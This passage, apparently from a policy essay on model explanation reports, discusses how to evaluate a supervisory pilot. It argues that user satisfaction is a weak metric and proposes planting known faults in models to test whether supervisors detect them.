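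An independent body could prevent this kind of manipulation, but the explanations could still be useless to their readers. The white paper suggests judging a pilot by how quickly reports arrive, how many disputes it resolves, how many rule breaches it uncovers and how satisfied its users are. The FCA's experiment suggests that satisfaction is a poor measure. A pilot could instead plant known faults in some of the models, as Kaur and colleagues did, and compare how many faults supervisors find with and without the report.
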